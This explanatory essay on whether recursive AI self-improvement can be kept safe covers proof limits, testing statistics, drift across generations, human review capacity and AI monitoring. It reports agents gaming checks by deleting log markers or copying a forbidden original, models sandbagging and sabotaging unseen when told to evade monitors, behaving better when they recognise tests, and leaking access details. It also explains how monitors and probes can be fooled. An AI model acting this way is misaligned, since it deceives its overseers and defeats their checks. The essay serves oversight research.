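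Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what the machine can do. Any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Schmidhuber accepts that even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove. With limited power, it must also ignore those whose proofs take too long to find. He does not think this should worry us, because people can't do much about a rewrite that has no proof of usefulness either.

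In practice, people do a great deal without proofs by trying things out. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that receives a new tool for running tests. Even a tool that seems obviously useful may help one agent and confuse another, depending on how the underlying model was trained. No one knows how to write axioms from which one could prove whether the tool will help.

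Another safety problem is that the machine proves only that a change is useful as its utility function defines usefulness. Suppose its reward came from the flawed grader in the earlier example, which gave good marks to programs that only looked finished. The machine could then validly prove that a rewrite producing more such programs was an improvement, even though the rewrite would make it worse at what people wanted from it.

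### Why a system cannot vouch for its own reasoning

Even a system with a perfect utility function would have trouble trusting a successor that reasons as it does. The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal system that includes arithmetic, and let □P mean "T proves P". Löb's theorem says that

if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

The statement in brackets says that if T proves P, then P is true. If T proved this statement for every P, then by the theorem it would also prove every P, including 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

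Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, explored what this means for agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose agent A acts only when T proves that the action is safe, and it wants to build a faster agent, B, that follows the same rule. A knows that B will do something only if T proves it safe. To approve B, A must infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe" for actions it has not examined, and Löb's theorem blocks that inference.

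A could check each of B's actions itself, but then it would gain little from building B. Or it could give B a weaker set of axioms, which A's stronger set can prove sound. B would then have to give its successor an even weaker set, so each generation would have less reasoning power than the last.

Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The paper defines trust between agents as not wanting to modify the other agent, given the chance. It then studies updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. If an agent's rewards depend only on how it behaves, not on how it thinks, and it chooses its whole plan at once, it never strictly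 prefers a plan that involves modifying itself.

Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation has no later self whose judgement it needs to trust. They can prove something similar for an agent that decides each case as it comes, but only by assuming that its separate decisions never work against one another, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They describe their results as sketches that are far from giving practical advice.

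Even a full solution would show only that an agent's properties persist, whether they are good or bad. People would still have to establish that the first agent had the right ones.

### What ten thousand clean tests are worth

All of these designs assume something definite to reason about, such as readable code and a formal goal, and a neural network offers much less of either. Its code is fairly short and mostly describes how to multiply and add numbers, while its behaviour depends on billions of weights that nobody wrote. Nobody has written a formal specification of how it should behave, either. Engineers can state formally that two trains must never occupy the same stretch of track, but they have no formal definition of an honest progress report. A proof completed before the next model is trained would also have to cover every set of weights that the training run might produce.

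Developers therefore test changes to these systems. Chen and colleagues rank the ways of judging an improvement from formal proof, the strongest, to a model's assessment of its own work, the weakest. They find that the systems with the best evidence of self-improvement use the stronger checks. Without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse.

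Suppose a model passes 10,000 safety tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/10,000

The tests therefore cannot exclude a failure rate of nearly 3 in 10,000 at this level of confidence. At that rate, a model that takes a million actions a day could fail about 300 times a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

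Safety testing takes much more work when a system improves itself, because the results apply only to the version tested. After each change, the developer has to start testing again, unless they can show that the change does not affect the property in question.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the grader recognises a failure when one occurs. If the 10,000 tests are 100 scenarios with 100 rewordings each, and a model either passes every version of a scenario or fails every version, the developer has only 100 independent results and the upper bound rises to about 3%. A model that can tell a test from real work may also behave better in the test, in which case the clean record would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

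### Does a safe property survive twenty generations?

Suppose each new model has a 99% chance of keeping a safety property of its predecessor, such as reporting failed tests honestly. The chance that the property survives 20 generations is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. To raise that to 95%, each generation would need about a 99.7% chance of keeping the property. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones for frontier models.

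Multiplying in this way assumes that the generations are independent, so each faces the same 1% risk whatever happened before. But a developer is likely to reuse its training data, graders and methods, and each model helps to build the next. The table shows how much the result can change while the first generation's risk stays at 1%.

| Assumption about the risk of losing the property | Chance that it survives 20 generations |
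|---|---|
| A separate 1% risk in every generation | 82% |
| A 1% chance that the method is flawed and fails at once; otherwise it never fails | 99% |
| A risk that grows by one percentage point per generation, from 1% to 20% | 10% |

A shared cause can therefore help, because a method that works once may keep working. But gradual damage can make further damage more likely. A slightly less honest model may write slightly less honest training examples, or tests that miss the problem. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the risks, cites an experiment in which small losses of alignment built up until the agents crossed a threshold and their alignment collapsed. The survey also reports that safety training tends to make models a little worse at reasoning, so a process that selects for performance would tend to steadily favor changes that undo it.

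### Experiments on change across generations

Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses tests in place of the proofs Schmidhuber required. It began as a simple coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent analyses the logs from its own tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the new version works and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

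After 80 rounds, performance had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The gains came from better tools and working methods around the underlying language models, which did not change.

The archive keeps many agents that score poorly, because a weak version may have strong descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that a greedy version of the search, which favours immediate gains, reached only 39.7%. If that result is typical, a rule that every change must be shown to help immediately would lose much of the improvement. A related system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. Its designers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing that performance exactly would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine.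 But nobody can know it exactly before the descendants exist, so the system has to estimate it from tests.

Systems can also exploit the tests used to evaluate them. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from claiming to have used tools that they had not used. Their check relied on markers in the agents' logs. One agent removed the markers and scored well because the check could no longer detect false claims. The agent did not need to alter the check itself. A system that produces its evaluator's data can therefore undermine the evaluation even if it cannot modify the evaluator.

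#### Traits that pass through training data

A flaw can also pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. When they trained a "student" model on those numbers, which never mentioned cats, it sometimes picked up the obsession. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also with a smaller open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B.

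For a developer whose models write training data for their successors, this would mean that reading the data is not enough to catch an inherited trait. But researchers disagree about how general the effect is. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on to a model and leaving the original weights unchanged. If so, successors that go through full training may not inherit traits this way. The GPT results are hard to interpret because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The experiment shows one way a trait could pass between models, but it is too early to assume that this could happen in frontier developers' training runs.

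#### Drift without an attacker

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested whether agents become less safe when they learn only from ordinary tasks. The agents stored their experience of harmless jobs in a simulated household and on the web, and every 20 steps the researchers measured how often attacks on the agents succeeded. The success rate rose sharply at first and then stayed high, and no model returned to its initial level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline. So much of the damage came early that the pattern does not fit a constant risk per step.

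*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether self-modification causes such failures. Agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records, and could rewrite their instructions, memory procedures or tools as they worked. The researchers then switched off further changes and compared each agent with a twin that had never modified itself. In one example, an agent adopted a rule after feedback on an early task, where the rule was useful. It later applied the rule in a different setting and disclosed access details that the task did not require, while its twin kept them private.

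Das and colleagues report that the self-modifying agents had safety failures with every model and every kind of change, while their twins remained safe. The self-modifying agents also completed more tasks in all but one comparison. But the researchers revised each task up to five times to find cases in which the changed agent failed and its twin did not. They also traced particular failures to particular changes. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary self-modification can cause unsafe behaviour, but it cannot show how often this happens in normal use.

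*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, likewise concludes that nobody in the field has established how common drift is when there is no attacker. Measuring it would require an ordinary stream of tasks, a fixed set of safety tests, and records of both the changes the system adopted and those it rejected. The survey also discusses a theoretical result that a system cannot modify itself continuously, stay completely isolated and keep its safety unchanged all at once. Because the proof depends on its formal assumptions, the survey treats the result as a design constraint, not a universal law. In practice, the result is a reason to keep some outside check on any system that continues to change.

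Most of this evidence comes from agents that change their notes, instructions and tools, which staff can read and restore. A frontier developer's main loop changes the model's weights, where the same kind of drift would be harder to spot and reverse. However, the developer also runs a new round of safety training for each model. The experiments therefore make drift a serious possibility for frontier models, but give no basis for a number like the 99% above.

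### "Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?"

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, published on 10 November, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) asks what it would mean to claim that RSI is safe. He argues that researchers lack a clear framework for thinking about its likely outcomes. His essay contains no proof that RSI is dangerous and no systematic experiment.

Part of Conitzer's evidence is a workshop he attended in October, run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. His group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to making sure an AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the answers varied so much because people had different futures in mind. Some imagined a stronger version of today's AI that still acts mainly through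 computers. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in ways people can follow, and still others imagined AI whose concepts humans cannot understand.

One workshop of people who were already worried is weak evidence about the state of the field. But the disagreement matters for any attempt at proof, because a proof has to specify what is being proved. A guarantee that an AI will not break into computers would be useful in the first of these futures but would help little in the last. Conitzer concludes that nobody can claim RSI is safe while its risks are so poorly understood. That is a fair conclusion about full RSI, though it leaves open how large the risk is.

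The same gap weakens the later part of his essay, where he models two parties deciding whether to start RSI. Starting brings a benefit of 1 and an expected harm of r to each party. In one version of the model, starting is good for both if r is 1/4 but bad even for the party that starts if r is 3/2. The result depends heavily on r, but Conitzer himself says nobody knows how to estimate it.

Conitzer's most important argument is that if people hand safety research over to AI completely, building that AI is the last alignment work they do, so they have to get it right. This resembles a practical form of Löb's obstacle, because the system's later judgements cannot independently confirm that its first ones were sound. The argument is much weaker if people test each generation and can go back to the previous one, because a mistake is then no longer final. Conitzer doubts that people could keep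 this up if development moved fast, since they would have little time and might not understand what they were judging.

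## Can people still understand the work they approve?

If nobody can prove in advance that a change to an AI system is safe, somebody has to judge it, and their approval means little if they do not understand the change. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from several countries, called for no AI system to improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that approval without comprehension does not meet that standard. They expect volume to be the first problem. People may run out of time to read AI output long before it becomes too advanced for any expert to follow, which is a long-standing worry among researchers.

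### When output doubles and reviewers' hours do not

Developers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reads before the team merges it. Suppose a team writes 200 pull requests a week and its reviewers have 100 hours to read them, or 30 minutes per request. AI then doubles the team's output to 400 requests a week.

If the reviewers still spend 30 minutes on each change, they review 200 a week and the backlog grows by 200. After ten weeks, 2,000 changes are waiting, and clearing them would take another ten weeks even if everyone stopped writing code. If the reviewers clear the queue every week instead, they can spend 15 minutes on each change.

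Reviewers miss more flaws when they spend less time on each change. Suppose one change in 50 has a serious flaw and reviewers find 60% of these flaws when they spend 30 minutes on each change. Before AI, they reviewed 200 changes a week, four of them flawed, and missed 1.6 flaws on average. With AI, output has doubled to 400 changes a week, eight of them flawed, and each review lasts 15 minutes. If reviewers find the same share of the remaining flaws in each quarter of an hour, they now find about 37% and miss about five a week, roughly three times as many as before.

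Even this may overstate how well short reviews work, because reviewers can spot some flaws only once they understand the whole change. To catch the faulty grader described earlier, a reviewer had to ask which programs the two graders disagreed about. A reviewer who only skimmed correct code and an accurate summary would probably not have thought to ask that.

### What happened at a company that doubled its output

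In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) tracked 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 to 44.3. To estimate how much of this rise was due to AI, the study compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for company-wide trends using colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Its main estimate is a gain of about 1.5 times, but the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI.

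The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review on average.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
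| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Combined with the growth in volume, these shares imply that the number of changes with a human comment rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and approved more of the others without comment. Changes labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, so the company had some of the backlog as well as the thinner review.

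Quality did not visibly suffer. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and after merging AI-written code they were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is the best available evidence that a company can cut human review without obvious harm. But He et al. warn that such measures miss many defects and maintenance problems, and a team can only reverse a bad change once someone notices the problem. Customers tend to notice faulty business software fairly soon, whereas a faulty training recipe may run without errors and still damage the next model.

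### Signs of thinner review in AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues studied review in public AI projects run by 224 organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code by the end. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in 2024. The review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight.

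Human comments per thousand lines, however, fell to 36% of their 2024 rate on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on the others, some of which probably involved AI that the researchers could not detect. If contributors write 2.8 times as much code and reviewers write as many comments as before, comments per line should fall to about 35%, so the figures are roughly what a fixed supply of human attention would produce. They don't prove that attention was fixed, since a careful reviewer may have nothing to say and an automated reviewer may already have pointed out the routine problems.

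Review was weakest for accounts that used automation to submit pull requests in bulk. People reviewed fewer than 30% of those pull requests, down from about half in 2024. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another analysis of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

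No frontier developer has published comparable figures, so the evidence from inside these companies is mostly anecdotal. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and adds that colleagues increasingly depend on models even to see what is going on. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced, though people still read the code a generation or so earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, says the company has reached a stage of AI adoption in which people step in only for exceptions.

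These remarks come from a handful of people, and Bodkin and colleagues chose them to support their case. Someone can also understand an experiment well without reading its code, as the heads of many scientific laboratories do. But Selsam and the Anthropic employee both describe losing track of the work itself, which is more serious than leaving the details to others.

### Can reviewers keep the skills they need?

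More time for review would not help much if reviewers could no longer understand the work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a system can make it harder to oversee, partly because its human supervisors lose their skills. The supervisor's job may also become harder because it involves several tasks at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, points out that someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while granting permissions, checking the agent's choices and foreseeing the consequences.

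Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points (the paper gives 17%), and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, probably because people working without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

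Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four who had it do all the coding finished fastest, in about 20 minutes, but averaged only 39%. Seven others who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors took about 22 minutes and averaged 65%. These groups are tiny and their members chose their own approach, so the second group may have scored higher because its members were more diligent.

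The experiment is good evidence that using AI can make it harder to learn something new. It did not test whether experts lose skills they already have, which was Bainbridge's concern, or whether the effect lasts. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot analysis in which students did much better on assignments with AI available than in supervised exams without it. But the exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so the researchers could not attribute the gap to AI.

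#### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

*Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge et al., 2026) uses the term "Cognitive Integrity Threshold" for the minimum understanding a supervisor needs. A person above the threshold can find errors in plausible output, reconstruct the reasoning behind a piece of work under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and call for help. Strength in one ability can't make up for the lack of another. A software engineer may forget a programming language's syntax and still be above the threshold, provided she knows what the program must never do and how it could fail.

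Lin and colleagues argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly at this point. In routine work, AI makes up for whatever the supervisor no longer understands, so nobody notices the loss until something unusual happens. More reliable AI could make this worse, because people get less practice at handling failures. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper offers no new data and does not show that a sharp threshold exists or where it would lie.

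They advise institutions to test supervisors regularly without AI help, for instance by planting a bug and asking them to diagnose it. This advice does not depend on a sharp threshold. If a supervisor fails, the institution should redesign the work, add a second reviewer or give the responsibility to someone who can carry it out, because a supervisor who can't is mainly there to take the blame.

### Comprehension audits

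Bodkin and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure for frontier developers. Independent auditors, ideally working inside the company, pick a piece of research and question the people who directed it and accepted its results. The auditors might pick a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to a training recipe, even if hundreds of agents did the work. They choose some cases at random and others because of signs of trouble, such as very little human review.

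The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis and might last 90 minutes. Staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. No single person has to know everything, as long as somebody in the group can explain each important aspect. How much they must know depends on the subject:

| Required understanding | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep | Design, how the code behaves, and why the team made its decisions |
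| Good familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited: no more than is usual in the field | What happens inside the model and the root causes of its behaviour |

A team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes a minor gap, or fail. After a failure, the company must pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on the work until the team has fixed the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal, and managers must not punish individuals for a poor result.

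In the grader example, an auditor could ask what the two graders disagreed about. A team that had never looked at the 2% would have trouble answering, and the audit might catch the problem before the long training run. But nobody has tried comprehension audits at a frontier developer, and it is unclear whether two auditors would give the same answers the same grades.

#### What they would cost

Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits, which would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, excluding setup. That is about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit, a small amount of work for a company that trains frontier models.

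If 10% of the company's contributions would fail an audit, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, since 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90. But even if all 22 pass, the true failure rate could be as high as 13% at the 95% confidence level. The audits can show that a company is losing its understanding of its research in general, but they are unlikely to find one dangerous change among thousands unless the auditors have another reason to examine it.

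Audits would burden teams more outside the meetings than in them, because any team might be audited and so every team would have to spend time understanding its work. In the example of the 400 pull requests, audits would not give the company any more hours for review. They would push it to slow down, hire more reviewers or let the backlog grow, while a rival may be doing none of these.

#### Could staff fake it?

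Staff could study the work just before the meeting, perhaps with an AI tutor. Bodkin and colleagues propose giving them little notice, asking follow-up questions and checking the records for signs that they understood the work when they approved it. These measures would make bluffing harder, but a capable AI can still brief a clever engineer on the work in an evening.

A ban on AI during the meeting would also need enforcing. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the next pilot despite a stricter warning. The researchers solved the problem by moving to another platform and recording participants' screens. The participants were paid online workers with little at stake, whereas a failed audit could delay a release worth a great deal of money. The auditors would also face pressure if the company paid them or could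 end their access.

#### The part nobody understands

The third row of the table makes the audits feasible, because nobody can fully explain why a large neural network behaves as it does. That row also limits what passing an audit can show. A team might describe its new training recipe perfectly without knowing that it will make the next model less honest. Bodkin and colleagues note that existing exams, such as those for nuclear operators, concern engineered systems with a well-understood theory behind them. An AI researcher who knows just as much about her own work may be far less able to predict its results.

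### Organisations already run on work that few people have read

The obvious objection to demanding full understanding is that it would hold AI to a standard that people never met. No one at a large company reads everything it produces. An airline's chief executive has not checked the maintenance records, and passengers are safe anyway. Even before AI took over the coding at the company that He and colleagues studied, 11% of changes had no human review and half had only a silent approval.

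This is a strong argument against requiring someone to read every line. But an airline can rely on unread records because a mechanic understood each repair and can answer questions about it, a separate inspector can check it, and faults usually show up in time to fix them. The analogy holds to the extent that AI-run research has similar protections.

If an agent wrote the code and nobody studied it, the only explanation available may come from the same model, possibly with the same blind spots. Thousands of copies of that model may all make the same mistake, which is less likely among thousands of engineers. Storing the agent's explanation in a database does not solve this. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) calls a stored answer "a resource" and argues that people collectively understand it only if they can connect it to what they know and use it.

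The analogy therefore works fairly well for an internal dashboard, where errors are easy to see and reverse, but badly for training data, graders and systems that monitor other AI, where an error can shape the next model before anyone notices.

This suggests that people should review some changes more closely than others. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. If only 40 of the 400 weekly changes affect training, grading or monitoring, the team could spend two and a half of its 100 hours on each, five times as long as before AI. The other 360 would depend entirely on automated checks. This would solve most of the volume problem, provided that somebody could reliably pick out the right 40 even when a change is mislabelled, as the faulty grader was when it was described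 as an efficiency gain.

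## Can automated monitors and tests do the checking instead?

A team that reads only its 40 most important changes a week has to rely on software to check the other 360, and increasingly that software is another AI model. An AI monitor can read every change, costs far less than an engineer and does not get tired. But it also makes mistakes, so someone has to know its error rate.

Researchers call it scalable oversight when weaker or already trusted AI systems help people judge stronger ones. The approach relies on checking work being easier than doing it. Most mathematicians can follow proofs they could never have found, and a monitor may similarly be able to recognise a bad training recipe even if it couldn't invent a good one.

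### How far can a weaker system oversee a stronger one?

One method is debate, in which two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, reads the transcript and decides which is right. In the example of the faulty grader, one copy would defend the change as a harmless saving, and the other would try to win by pointing to the 2% of programs that the two graders marked differently. The judge could then examine one claim instead of searching the whole proposal for problems.

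In nested oversight, people first establish that they can trust a fairly weak model. That model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises the next if it proves trustworthy. This suits a company that already builds its models in sequence.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often such a chain would hold. They had language models play four games in which one model tries to defeat oversight and another, the guard, tries to stop it. They then rated the players with the Elo system used in chess, in which a guard rated G beats an opponent rated H with probability

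p = 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A player who is 400 points ahead should therefore win about 10 games in 11. Engels and colleagues compared models' skill at each game with their general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They used this comparison to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points above the first guard in general ability.

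| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after reading both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with other players, who among them is the hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw that another model has put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

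The success rates fall further as the capability gap grows. Debate did best because more capable judges made better decisions, while more capable debaters were hardly any better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attackers more than the guards, mostly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. They hid those working backdoors no better than weaker models did.

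Adding steps to the chain narrows the gap at each one, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the target is 400 points stronger than the guard, but the task favors the guard enough that a single step succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each would succeed 76% of the time and the whole chain 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each would succeed 85% of the time, but the whole chain only 52% of the time. If the task gives the guard no advantage, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and a chain of two only 6%, so extra steps reduce the chance of success.

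These percentages do not predict how often oversight would fail at a frontier developer. The researchers told the stronger model to resist, which a well-aligned model would not do, and they used simple games and models that are now old. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. But the debaters always argued against each other, whereas more advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

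It is better established that the gap in strength between monitor and agent matters than exactly what effect it has. In an experiment described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents tried to carry out a hidden second task alongside their assigned one, and the monitor's accuracy depended on its strength relative to the agent's. Faster progress makes the gap harder to manage, because a developer has to either use a monitor that is further behind the newest model or trust each new model as a monitor after less time to study it.

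### What a monitor can look at

The plainest evidence is the record of what a system does, such as the commands it runs, the code it changes and the messages it sends. A system has to act at some point to cause harm, so developers can hardly do without this record. But a single action rarely reveals its purpose. An agent that downloads a file may be doing its job or looking for the answers to a test, and a plan divided among many agents may consist of steps that each look harmless.

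Training can make an agent's actions less informative by rewarding bad ones until they become routine. OpenAI described a case in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, discussed below. During training, it asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it, and the grader rewarded the result. If a developer then penalises only the cheating its monitor catches, training will also favour cheating in ways the monitor misses.

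Many models write out a chain of thought before they act, which can reveal a plan in time to stop it. It can also explain an ambiguous action. For example, an agent may write that it is downloading a file to find the answers. But training can weaken this evidence. If a grader penalizes a model for writing about cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by cheating without mentioning it. OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought for this reason.

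Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it runs. A probe is a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in these numbers, for instance from examples in which researchers told the model to lie. It can detect lying even when the model's written output doesn't reveal it. But a model that lies without being told to may produce a different pattern, and researchers have few confirmed examples of such lying to train a probe on. Further training can also shift the patterns, so researchers need to recheck the probe on each new model. If a developer trains a model to satisfy the probe, the model may learn to represent the same thing in a form the probe doesn't recognise.

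Evaluators can also put a model in a staged situation and watch what it does. They can give it dangerous opportunities that they would never offer in real use, and repeat the test thousands of times. This works only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

### Reasoning that is becoming harder to read

Chain-of-thought monitoring has become central to OpenAI's safety plans, but its newest model is harder to monitor this way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra controls its own chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast reports that the score for chain-of-thought control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. The system card calls the decline in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled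 for its new Astra model*.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI stresses that the findings come largely from such adversarial tests. It saw no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Astra would therefore probably still have to write out any plan that needed a lot of thought, so the greater risk is from harmful acts that need little.

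OpenAI also found that Astra was better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, so the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour. If each model misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's, the flags would halve even though behaviour had not improved. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned, so missed cases are unlikely to explain the whole drop. Still, a developer can't conclude from a fall in flags alone that behaviour has improved without separately measuring how much its monitor misses.

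Part of the public concern was about Astra's "looped" network, which can run its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces the next word. This allows more of the work to take place in numbers that people can't read. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. It is unclear how much of Astra's decline is due to its design.

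In response, OpenAI now runs misalignment monitors whenever customers use Astra with tools, as it does internally. This takes significant computing power. OpenAI also concluded that it needs auditing methods that do not depend on the chain of thought.

### Models that know they are being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. METR reported in early 2026 that AI systems typically have it, can choose to behave better during tests, and do so. METR did not give a rate, but suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, recognises 95% of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. It will fail only 0.05% of tests, so evaluators will underestimate the problem by a factor of 20. Running more tests of the same kind would make their estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

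Training can increase evaluation awareness even when nobody intends it. A model trained for months on artificial tasks with automatic graders gets a lot of practice at working out what graders reward. Developers can try to select against this. In one experiment on automated safety training, researchers rejected any training method that made the model more likely to recognise tests.

METR is considering more realistic simulations but doubts whether they are feasible. It is also exploring probes and monitors that detect signs that a model is thinking about being tested. Evaluators could use these to identify which results to distrust, but the tools depend on chains of thought and internal patterns, which training can make less informative.

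### Three thousand false alarms a day

Even a very accurate monitor can produce more alerts than people can read. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once on its most-used internal platform in August. If each agent took 100 actions a day and a monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless actions, the 3 million daily actions would produce about 3,000 false alarms. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 500 hours, or a full working day for about 63 people.

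Almost all of that time would go to reviewing harmless actions. If three of the 3 million actions were dangerous and the monitor caught all three, about one alert in 1,000 would be real. A reviewer who handled 48 alerts a day would see a real one about once a month, and would have to recognise it after hundreds of harmless ones that looked similar.

The developer could make the monitor less sensitive. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would cut the work to 50 hours a day, but a monitor that flags fewer harmless actions normally also misses more dangerous ones. A second AI could sort the alerts first. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms, 150 would remain, or 25 hours of work. But it would sometimes dismiss a real alert, and it could not catch anything the first monitor had missed.

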